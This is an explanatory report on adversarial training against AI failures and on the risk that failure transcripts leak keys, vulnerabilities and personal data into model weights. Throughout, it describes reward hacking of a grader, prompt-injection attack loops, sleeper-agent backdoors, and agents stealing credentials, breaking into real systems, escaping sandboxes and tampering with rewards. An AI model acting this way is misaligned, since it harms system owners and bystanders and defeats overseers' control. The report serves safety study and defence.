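# Adversarial training on a model's worst failures, and the risk of memorising the sensitive data in them

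## What does it mean to train a model on its worst failures?

In adversarial training, developers try to make a machine-learning model more reliable by searching for inputs or situations in which it fails, then training it to behave well in them. For chatbots and AI agents, the training material is often a record of something the model did, and such records can contain working passwords, details of unpatched software flaws or personal data. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to fit the training text. A password in that text may therefore leave a trace in the weights, even if the developers only wanted to stop the model from using it.

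We will use an invented example throughout. A company is training a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, on thousands of repair jobs. Each job consists of a code repository with a fault in it, and a separate program, the grader, scores the agent's work by running hidden tests on it. In one episode, the agent fails to repair the fault. While looking through the file system, it comes across a deployment key, a string of characters that lets its holder install software on the company's servers. It also comes across a bug in the grader. It uses the key to reach the machine where the grader runs, then exploits the bug to make the grader report a pass, and receives full marks. An engineer notices the next day. Patching the grader will take weeks, so to discourage the behaviour in the meantime, she replaces the full marks with the lowest possible reward and puts the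 episode back into training as a failure transcript. The transcript contains the task, the output of every command and everything the agent wrote, including the key and a working demonstration of the bug.

In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) sketched the half of this story that concerns the bug, and real training runs have come close to the rest. *Incident-Arena* (2026) mentions an agent that ran code on the grading machine through a flaw in the environment, and *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports an incidence of 2.4 to 19.4% for agents editing the test files before the developers added defences. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. Training reinforces such behaviour just as it would reinforce a real solution (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). The engineer therefore can't leave the episode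 as it was, because the full marks would teach the agent to do the same again.

### Search, selection, retraining

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the general method as finding the inputs that a model handles worst and using them as training data. The team, at the research group Redwood Research, tested it on a deliberately simple task. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, a classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that contained an injury it would miss. They could submit a passage if the classifier scored it below 0.05 for injury and they believed that somebody in it had been hurt. Human labellers also judged the submissions and found no injury in many of them. The team then trained a new classifier on all the data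 gathered so far and began another round with a different kind of attack.

The search had three rounds: contractors working unaided, automatic paraphrases of their successes, and contractors with a tool that suggested word substitutions. About 10% of the passages in the initial training set contained an injury, compared with 46% of those that contractors wrote unaided and 62% of those they wrote with the tool.

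*Active Attacks* (2025) notes that older work called this cycle "build-break-fix". Much of the breaking is now automatic. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which one model attacks and others defend. The attacker may alter a single tool response or a few unimportant files in the defender's task. It earns reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task. OpenAI has used attackers from this series to train every production model since GPT-5.2. Attack data can also come from human testers or from real attacks on deployed products, in which case the transcript may contain anything the product had access to.

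In the running example, the agent found its own failure by trial and error, and an engineer spotted it by reading logs, with no deliberate attack. Developers also look for exploitable weaknesses on purpose. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated "hack agent" that probes training environments for these weaknesses and for leaked solutions.

Developers train on the worst failures partly because people can carefully review only a small share of a model's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people checking a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the finished system produces hundreds of millions. If a failure occurs once in a million outputs, reviewing 30,000 of them gives about a 3% chance of finding it, yet 300 million outputs would contain some 300 cases. That hardly matters if each case is a clumsy sentence, but if each is a breach of somebody's server, an excellent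 average score is almost useless to the developer. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a separate goal, "high-stakes reliability", which means avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment while keeping average performance good. Transcripts of severe failures are rare and useful for this goal, so a developer who has one will want to use it.

### What training does to a model's probabilities

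A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. After "The dog barked at the", to borrow an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". For a whole text one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

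$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Multiplying the token probabilities makes random secrets very hard to guess. Suppose the deployment key has 16 characters, drawn at random from 36 letters and digits, with one token for each character. A model that has never been exposed to the key has at best a 1/36 chance of guessing each character, so its chance of guessing the whole key is about one in $8 \times 10^{24}$.

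Supervised fine-tuning is further training that makes example texts more likely, token by token. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given probability 0.01 has a penalty of 4.6 and one given 0.9 has a penalty of 0.1. The engineer might write an example episode in which the agent finds the key, leaves it alone and reports it, and then fine-tune the model on that episode. Lambert notes that developers usually exclude the prompt from the calculation so that the model learns to produce responses and not user queries. But the agent's report is part of the response, so if it quotes the key, fine-tuning will directly teach the model the key, even though the episode shows good behaviour.

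A reward model is a separate model that scores outputs. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. The difference between the two scores gives the predicted probability that the judge preferred the first answer, so scores of 2 and 0 correspond to 88%. For the coding agent, a reward model should score an honest "I could not fix this" above a pass obtained with a stolen key. To learn this, it must also be trained on the failure transcript, and its own weights could then memorise the sensitive data in it.

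In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from a reward model or, as in the running example, from tests. According to Lambert, outputs that score below a baseline lead to updates that make them less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning only reinforces its demonstrations. The agent's bad episode therefore becomes a negative example. Because the agent typed the key into a command, the key's characters are among the tokens that the update makes less likely.

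Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, gets a similar effect from a fixed set of answer pairs, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it with this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_c) - s(y_r))\big)\right], \quad \text{where } s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

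The symbols are less forbidding than they look:

- $x$ is the prompt, here the repair job and everything the agent had seen up to that point.
- $y_c$ is the chosen answer, in which the agent reports the key, and $y_r$ is the rejected one, in which it uses the key.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage.
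- $s(y)$, the difference between the logarithms of those two probabilities, measures how far training has moved an answer. It is zero at the start, positive if the answer has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely.
- $\beta$ is a number that the developer sets. A small $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference copy.
- $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs in the data.

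At the start $s$ is zero for both answers, the square bracket holds $\log 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. Suppose the chosen answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer a hundred times less likely, with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss falls only to 0.46. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's pull on the weights shrinks as the model comes to rank the two answers correctly, but here it has shrunk only from 0.5 to 0.37. To bring it down to 0.01, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's would have to grow by a factor of about $10^{20}$ from its starting value. That is less extreme than it sounds, because the change is spread over a transcript of several hundred tokens. Still, DPO can keep lowering the probability of a rejected text long after the model has, for practical purposes, stopped producing it. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it can fall even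 if the chosen answer becomes no more likely. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further.

The $\beta$ in this formula stands in for a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) In reinforcement learning the penalty is explicit, and training maximises

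$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward and the second term averages $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the model's own outputs. An answer that has gone from a probability of 0.01 to 0.04 adds 1.39 to that average each time it comes up; with $\beta$ at 0.1 this costs 0.14 of reward. One might hope that the penalty would also keep secrets out of the weights, and in one direction it helps. If the agent began to write the deployment key unprompted, the penalty would be steep, because the reference copy found that string wildly improbable. But the average covers only what the model now produces. A text that training has pushed towards zero almost never comes up, and so the penalty does little to limit how far down it goes.

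### What it means for a model to keep a secret

A model memorises a training example when its weights store details specific to that example, which somebody can then reproduce or detect. Lemley and Cooper explain memorisation as an unusually high probability on particular training sequences, and compare the result to a die weighted to land on 3 in 95% of throws. If the model gives each correct character of the 16-character key a probability of 0.95, it produces the whole key 44% of the time, up from one in $8 \times 10^{24}$. Producing the key is called extraction, which is evidence of memorisation but distinct from it. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly test for extraction by giving the model 50 tokens of a training text and checking whether the next 50 match.

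Defining memorisation as giving a string high probability is too narrow for negative examples. A model that gives the real key a far lower probability than other random strings of the same length has also stored information about that key.

This report discusses two kinds of secret, credentials and vulnerabilities. A credential is a password, access key or token that lets its holder into a system until somebody revokes it, like the deployment key. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in a training environment that people can exploit until somebody fixes it, like the bug in the grader. A model must memorise a credential exactly for it to be useful to an attacker, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work. But a model that retained only the gist of the grader's bug could have retained everything an attacker needs.

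### The conflict

Roger writes in his abstract that in adversarial training "it is common practice to train against the most egregious failures", and that these examples may include leaked passwords or security vulnerabilities. He offers no survey of developers to support the first claim, but the aim of high-stakes reliability also favours the practice, and in 2026 Wallace and colleagues called adversarial training with reinforcement learning a common method for making models robust.

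Training on the unedited transcript may help the lesson carry over to new situations, because the transcript keeps the details. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns in a small dataset and remain vulnerable to others. Something similar could happen with a sanitised transcript. If the engineer replaces the key with a row of X's and the bug with a vague note, the agent may learn to leave rows of X's alone rather than real keys. But engineers can't simply delete a sensitive detail from the model after training. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build these systems typically don't know where a model stores a given piece of information. Every copy of the weights also contains whatever the original memorised.

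How serious the conflict is depends partly on whether realism requires real secrets, which the example leaves open. Attackers in the GPT-Red system try to steal simulated private data, which suggests that a situation can be realistic even when the password in it is made up. Using made-up secrets is easy in an environment built for the purpose, but harder with a transcript from a live system that already contains a real key.

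The other question is whether punishing the agent stores the secret at all. There is a decent argument that it need not, because the key was already in the agent's context when the agent typed it. The update might therefore teach only "do not copy keys into commands", which doesn't require storing any particular key in the weights. Roger worries that training a model never to use a bug again could instead make it memorise the bug, and that this knowledge could later surface in another context. He calls this "negative knowledge", and his experiment, on a small model in a contrived set-up, found a weak but measurable case of it.

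## How do developers do this, and does it make models safer?

The evidence suggests developers have reason to keep training models on their failures, even though stopping would avoid the risk of negative knowledge. Adversarial training makes models harder to break with attacks like the ones in their training. It is less certain whether it also prevents unfamiliar failures. The evidence for this was thin for years and has improved in 2026, but there are serious exceptions.

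### Redwood's injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries in fiction as their test case because people with no special expertise could recognise a failure. The story-writing model, fine-tuned on fan fiction, was given three sentences and generated a fourth. If the classifier's injury score for the new sentence was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. A sentence describing an injury that the classifier missed counted as a catastrophic failure.

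The contractors' tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. A contractor could begin with a description of an obvious injury and rework it word by word until the classifier no longer flagged it.

Before adversarial training, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. After all three rounds, they needed 44 and 26 minutes. The abstract of the conference version reports that the time without the tool tripled, but the full paper reports that it rose by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The improvement is real but modest for a project about avoiding even one catastrophe, since a contractor who needs 26 minutes per failure could still find about 18 in an eight-hour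 day.

Adversarial training did not visibly improve the classifier on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 100,000 new story continuations without any attacker, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two. They attribute much of this reliability to their very cautious threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The original classifier missed so few injuries that the test could hardly have detected a benefit from adversarial training.

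The remaining failures seemed milder. A researcher rated ten successful attacks on each version of the classifier, without knowing which version each had fooled. The worst attack on the original classifier was a conversation about a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final version only implied that somebody's father had died. However, the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they still constructed examples with direct injuries. The way the contractors searched may therefore explain some of the apparent mildness.

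### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

Ziegler and colleagues also tried to fine-tune a language model to do the attacking, but failed. OpenAI had a working attacker by 2025. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used it to protect Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can read pages, click and type for the user. The threat is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter.

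The loop works as follows:

1. The attacker, a language model, drafts an injection.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and every action it took.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before it commits to a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker on its successes and failures.
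5. OpenAI trains new versions of the browser agent against the best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed.
6. Engineers use the attack records to improve other defences, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context.

The second step gives the attacker a full record of the attempt, not just a pass or fail result. Some of these attacks take tens or even hundreds of steps, and the record shows where an attempt went wrong. It also gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

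OpenAI also feeds real attacks into the loop by emulating new tactics it sees attackers use against its products. An emulated attack can reproduce the tactic without the victim's mail, so this method need not put anyone's private data into training. OpenAI does not explain whether it ever trains on original records of real attacks as well.

When the company described the loop, it had already released the newly trained agent to all Atlas users. But it didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the training, the number of attacks, or any test on kinds of attack left out of the training, so readers can't tell from its account alone how much safer the agent became. The company calls the results "early promise" and thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

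### The figures from 2026

GPT-Red, from the same line of work, has much better results. In each round of its training, the system picks a task, a place to insert an attack, and a goal such as making the agent post an access key to a web address. The attacker practises on the defender and then submits one final attack, and the defender resumes its task from that point. The attacker gets no reward if it has altered something a real attacker couldn't reach. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders so that it wouldn't specialise in the quirks of one.

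An early version of GPT-Red learned to write injections that imitated the agent's chain of thought, which the agent treated as its own earlier reasoning. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The company found no loss of ordinary capabilities, which matters because a model can also become hard to attack by refusing to do much.

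GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. It failed on 3.77% of indirect injections, where the attack is hidden in material that the agent reads while working, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The next model, GPT-6 Astra, failed on 0.21% of indirect injections, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

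OpenAI ran those tests with its own attackers. The security company Gray Swan provides a partial check, with 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the chance would be at most about 3% if the attempts were independent and the model failed at the rate OpenAI measured internally. Gray Swan's attacks were evidently harder for the model to resist than OpenAI's own.

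Comparing successive releases can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the models also differ in their data, size and general ability. None of these figures measure any loss of privacy it causes, either.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

All of these methods require a person or a model to find an input that causes the failure, but latent adversarial training does not. As a language model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The adversary makes a small change to these numbers instead of rewriting the text, and training teaches the model to behave well despite the change.

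Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model before the chosen layer and $g$ is the part after it. The adversary picks the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that maximises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the correct output $y_i$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise that worst-case loss.

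The reasoning is that a model can receive far more different texts than it has internal concepts. The coding agent might find a stolen key in a configuration file, a chat log or an error message. If all three activate something like "here is a credential I could use", then a disturbance at that level could stand in for all of them, and for situations nobody has thought of. The disturbance can also produce activations that no real text would cause. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it may compensate for failures that developers don't know about.

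Researchers tested latent adversarial training by planting trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and by attacking the trained models with methods not used in training. In the image tests, it improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. But on Redwood's injury data, its advantage was only about 1%, and that was over a method that perturbed the model's word embeddings, not the text itself. In some configurations, both kinds of training made a language model more susceptible to its trojan, even though the training examples didn't contain the trigger.

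A later version is more effective on language models. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary steer the model towards a specific harmful answer instead of away from the correct one. They combined this with a related method that perturbs the embeddings, and tested the combination on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. One attack, which writes the beginning of the model's answer for it, succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model. Ordinary refusal training lowered this to 13.5%, and the combined method lowered it to 6.8%. The score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

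On the older Llama 2, they compared their method with R2D2, which trains on adversarial text found by a computationally intensive automated search. Their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the model. They still found manual attacks that broke their Llama 3 model.

Latent adversarial training does not require transcripts of real incidents. Casper and colleagues' version needs no examples of the failure. Sheshadri and colleagues' more effective version needs prompts paired with harmless and harmful answers, and the refusal training it builds on uses the harmful answers as negative examples, pushing the model away from them. With this version, the engineer would not have to find every situation in which her agent might misuse a key, but she would still need text in which it does so. She could invent that text. Sheshadri and colleagues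 had another language model write their harmful answers.

### Does the lesson carry over to new failures?

In Redwood's study, adversarial training gave some protection against attacks the classifier had not been trained on. Each round slowed attackers who used the rewriting tool, even before the classifier had seen any examples made with it. But all three rounds targeted the same classifier on the same kind of story, and many of the attacks were paraphrases of earlier ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that adversarial training often falls short because models memorise examples or learn superficial features of the attacks instead of the intended concept. A classifier could, for example, learn to flag oddly chosen words without getting better at recognising injuries.

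In their work on "sleeper agents", which Sheshadri and colleagues discuss, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. They found that adversarial training could strengthen this hidden behaviour instead of removing it. A model can evidently behave well on every example its developers show it and still have the underlying problem.

Developers have responded with tests that are harder to pass by memorising. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker against each defended model, so the attacker can adapt to what the defence changed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains a new defender on each batch of attacks, then tests it on attacks from outside the batch. This measures how much a defender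 learns from the batch rather than how often the attacks in it succeed.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include the best recent evidence that what a model learns from this training carries over to new situations. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had produced none of the training data, and the model still refused at high rates. A second test is closer to the coding agent's failure. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models break into target systems to retrieve a secret "flag", and planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says it built no training environments to imitate this test or the real incident that inspired it,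 but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions whenever they arose in other training tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over.

But the UK's AI Security Institute got a different result from the same model when it simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute could not determine how much Astra's actions depended on its suspicion that the environment was simulated. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's perfect score, since a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual.

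OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. Serious flags for misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. In one case Astra, whose task was to investigate duplicate notifications, found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. Astra had done well on the planted flags, yet this is nearly what the agent in the running example did with the deployment key.

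Results from Anthropic's models are similarly uneven. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. In a recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks that updated training, including extra alignment environments, may explain part of the improvement. Its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog report substantial progress on an older set of blackmail scenarios but describe concerning behaviour in new ones. Because they were searching for failures, their results are weak evidence of how common failures are, but they do show that good results on the old scenarios didn't rule out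 concerning behaviour in new ones.

Newer models aren't always more robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for the later Fable 5.1, although the Fable 5.1 test used a different attacker model.

On balance, adversarial training does more than fix individual cases, at least when developers train on a wide range of them. The improvement carries over fairly well to new attackers with the same goal, but less reliably to new situations. Variety therefore matters more than any single transcript, however alarming. If the coding agent can learn to leave credentials alone from hundreds of invented episodes, training on the episode with the real key may add little.

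### Punishing a failure or undoing it

Developers sometimes respond to a failure by fixing the training environments that caused it, rather than by training against it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during training, Claude Mythos Preview had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned the behaviour. Later that spring, it froze its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and put the flagged ones back only after fixing them.

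In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. Being rewarded for cheating in training led the model to much more harmful behaviour in simulations, where it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward.

Whether a developer punishes a failure or undoes it affects which secrets the model may memorise. When a developer penalises cheating as it arises, as OpenAI does, any credential the agent typed is part of the update. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and leaving the episode out also discards anything the weights had absorbed from it. The engineer in the running example could do this and suspend the affected repair jobs until somebody fixes the grader. She would lose some training time, and the agent would learn nothing about leaving keys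 alone, so it might well use the next one it finds. This method also wouldn't help with a failure that first appears after release, because there may be no identifiable stretch of bad training to undo.

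## What sensitive material do the worst failures contain?

The transcript of a severe failure is more likely than ordinary text to contain a real secret, because obtaining the secret is often part of the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the four break-ins by Claude models mentioned earlier. In each, the model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise set at a fictional company, and a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. There were seven runs in all, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

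Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. In four runs, it extracted credentials for the company's application and infrastructure and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most aggressive run, the model counted 433 users, downloaded their email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted an account. A transcript can therefore contain the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the test.

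Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its credentials, which the model used to open the company's live database. After an internal research model's assigned target shut down automatically, the model searched elsewhere and used tokens and passwords to get into an unrelated company's systems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password on an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

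Anthropic does not say that it trained any model on these transcripts, and the training it describes in response uses purpose-built environments. The incidents are evidence of what a severe transcript can contain, but they don't show that such material has reached a training set.

The comparable training episodes that Anthropic describes involved made-up data. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning, correctly, that it was in a simulation. In one episode it paid with a colleague's credit card, but the application was a mock-up, so training on that transcript would not put anyone's money at risk. Real secrets get into transcripts when someone mistakenly connects an environment to a real system, or when the agent is doing real work.

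Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports several cases in which earlier versions of the model obtained credentials that the company had deliberately kept from them, including credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. In a separate test, a simulated user asked one of these versions to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. The details were then public as well as in the transcript, so a web crawler could in principle have collected them for somebody else's training data.

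It is hard to say how often this happens. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training episodes, and found no further incidents as severe as the four. But the search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed keys that agents found inside the company's own systems.

### Keys in ordinary data

Better figures are available for ordinary text. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes Truffle Security's scan of 2.67 billion web pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that developers use to train language models. The scanner counted a secret only if it could use it to authenticate with the relevant service. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. About 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, and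 one key appeared 57,029 times. The scanner also found far more strings that looked like secrets but that it couldn't verify.

The title slightly overstates the evidence. Leon names DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, because its models are trained on Common Crawl, but the scan covered the public archive, not DeepSeek's own dataset, and the company may have filtered out some of these pages.

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) looked for keys in 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code, held between April 2023 and May 2024. A search for typical patterns found something resembling a key in 1,380 of them, but many were placeholders for the user to fill in. A classifier discarded most of these and left 209 conversations. The researchers read those by hand and found real keys in 111, or about one in 750 of the original set. Users had supplied the key in 84 conversations,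 but often the same one repeatedly, so only 34 were distinct. Although the dataset was anonymised, some of the keys were still in use when the researchers wrote up their results, so they withheld the list.

Their classifier also shows that a scanner's test score can be far too optimistic. The researchers trained and tested it on invented strings, and it wrongly accepted only 0.24% of the placeholders in the test set. At that rate, about three placeholders should have survived among the real conversations, but 98 of the 209 survivors contained no real key. The researchers don't say how many real keys the classifier rejected, so one in 750 is probably an underestimate.

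In both datasets, about one item in a thousand contains a real key, whereas all four of Anthropic's incidents involved real credentials. Anthropic singled out those incidents because they involved unauthorised access, so they are not a representative sample. But a developer who collects the worst failures for adversarial training selects them in much the same way, so the rate in ordinary text is a poor guide to the rate in that collection.

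### Credentials, vulnerabilities, personal data and dangerous instructions

Besides keys, a failure transcript can contain vulnerabilities, personal data (information about an identifiable person) and dangerous instructions (text that would help somebody do serious harm, such as working malware). Some of these may be more troublesome to train on than keys, though keys are the easiest to count.

| | Can somebody revoke or fix it? | Exact string or idea? | How long does it stay harmful? | Can software detect it? |
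|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | Yes, quickly, once its owner knows about the leak | Exact string | Until it expires or somebody revokes it | Often, especially if it has a standard format |
| Vulnerability | Yes, but somebody must write a patch and users must install it | Idea | Until the last affected system has the patch | Unreliably, and sometimes only with knowledge of the surrounding system |
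| Personal data | Mostly no | Either | Often for the person's lifetime | Email addresses and phone numbers, yes; descriptions of a person, much less well |
| Dangerous instructions | No, though defenders can sometimes block the method | Idea | As long as the method works | The general subject, yes; the part that matters, less well |

If the engineer in the running example revokes the deployment key before training, it hardly matters whether the agent memorises it. Revocation is by far the best protection for a credential, but somebody has to notice the leak and be able to reach the owner. Truffle Security had no practical way to explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, so it went to the companies that had issued the most affected keys, and they revoked or replaced several thousand. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until at least August.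 If a developer had trained on that transcript in the meantime, the credentials in it could still have worked, since their owner may have had no reason to change them.

Personal data generally can't be revoked. A person can change an email address, but the people whose chat histories Opus 4.7 retrieved can't undo those conversations. Software can also miss personal data that has no fixed format, such as "the finance director who was off sick in March". The phrase contains no name or number, but everybody at the company would know who it meant.

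An agent normally reads a key or a customer's address in its environment, but it may write dangerous instructions, such as malware, from what it already knows. The transcript then adds little that wasn't already in the weights, unless the agent copied the method from a web page or worked it out by experiment. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, including the malicious package, but withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. This suggests it considered the victims' details more sensitive than the method.

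Software is quite good at recognising that a transcript is about hacking, but its flags are too imprecise for removing sensitive data. When Anthropic ran its cybersecurity classifiers on the actions in the first three incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. A developer who deleted every flagged turn would lose a large part of the episode and still not know which of the remaining turns contained somebody's password.

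The cleaning software also has to tell real secrets from invented ones, and the agent's commentary can mislead it. While Mythos 5 was attacking real systems, its written reasoning treated 72% of what its tools returned as part of a simulation. It clearly identified signs of the real internet only three times. Anthropic then showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. Similarly, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. A scanner for real credentials would probably do better if it read the tool outputs without the agent's explanations.

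### Why a vulnerability is harder to remove than a key

The deployment key in the running example is a fixed string of 16 characters, so the engineer can search the transcript for it and replace it. She should also look for encoded copies and for places where the agent split the key in two. Even if she hadn't noticed the key, she could check the transcript against the company's list of current keys.

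The bug in the grader has no such fixed text, and may appear in the agent's reasoning, the command that exploited it, an error message from a failed attempt and the final summary. Even if the engineer deleted both the command and the explanation, the record would still show that the agent reached the grading machine, sent it something and saw a failing score turn into a pass, which is a strong hint about where to look. To decide how much to remove, the engineer has to understand the bug well enough to judge what a reader could reconstruct from the remaining text.

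Automatic scanners are of limited help even when the faulty code is visible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran four of them on 1,203 regular expressions, the patterns programmers write to match text. Some take so long on certain inputs that an attacker can use them to freeze a program. One scanner flagged 568 patterns as vulnerable and another flagged 16. A slow pattern may also be harmless if no outsider can choose the text it runs on.

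Random numbers raise the same difficulty. An ordinary random number generator is fine for shuffling cards, but using one to create passwords is a vulnerability. The researchers found code that generated random numbers in 3,032 conversations, but after checking by hand they counted only 17 real weaknesses. Scanning a failure transcript is even harder because the transcript may not include the faulty program. The agent may have found the bug just by trying things and watching the results.

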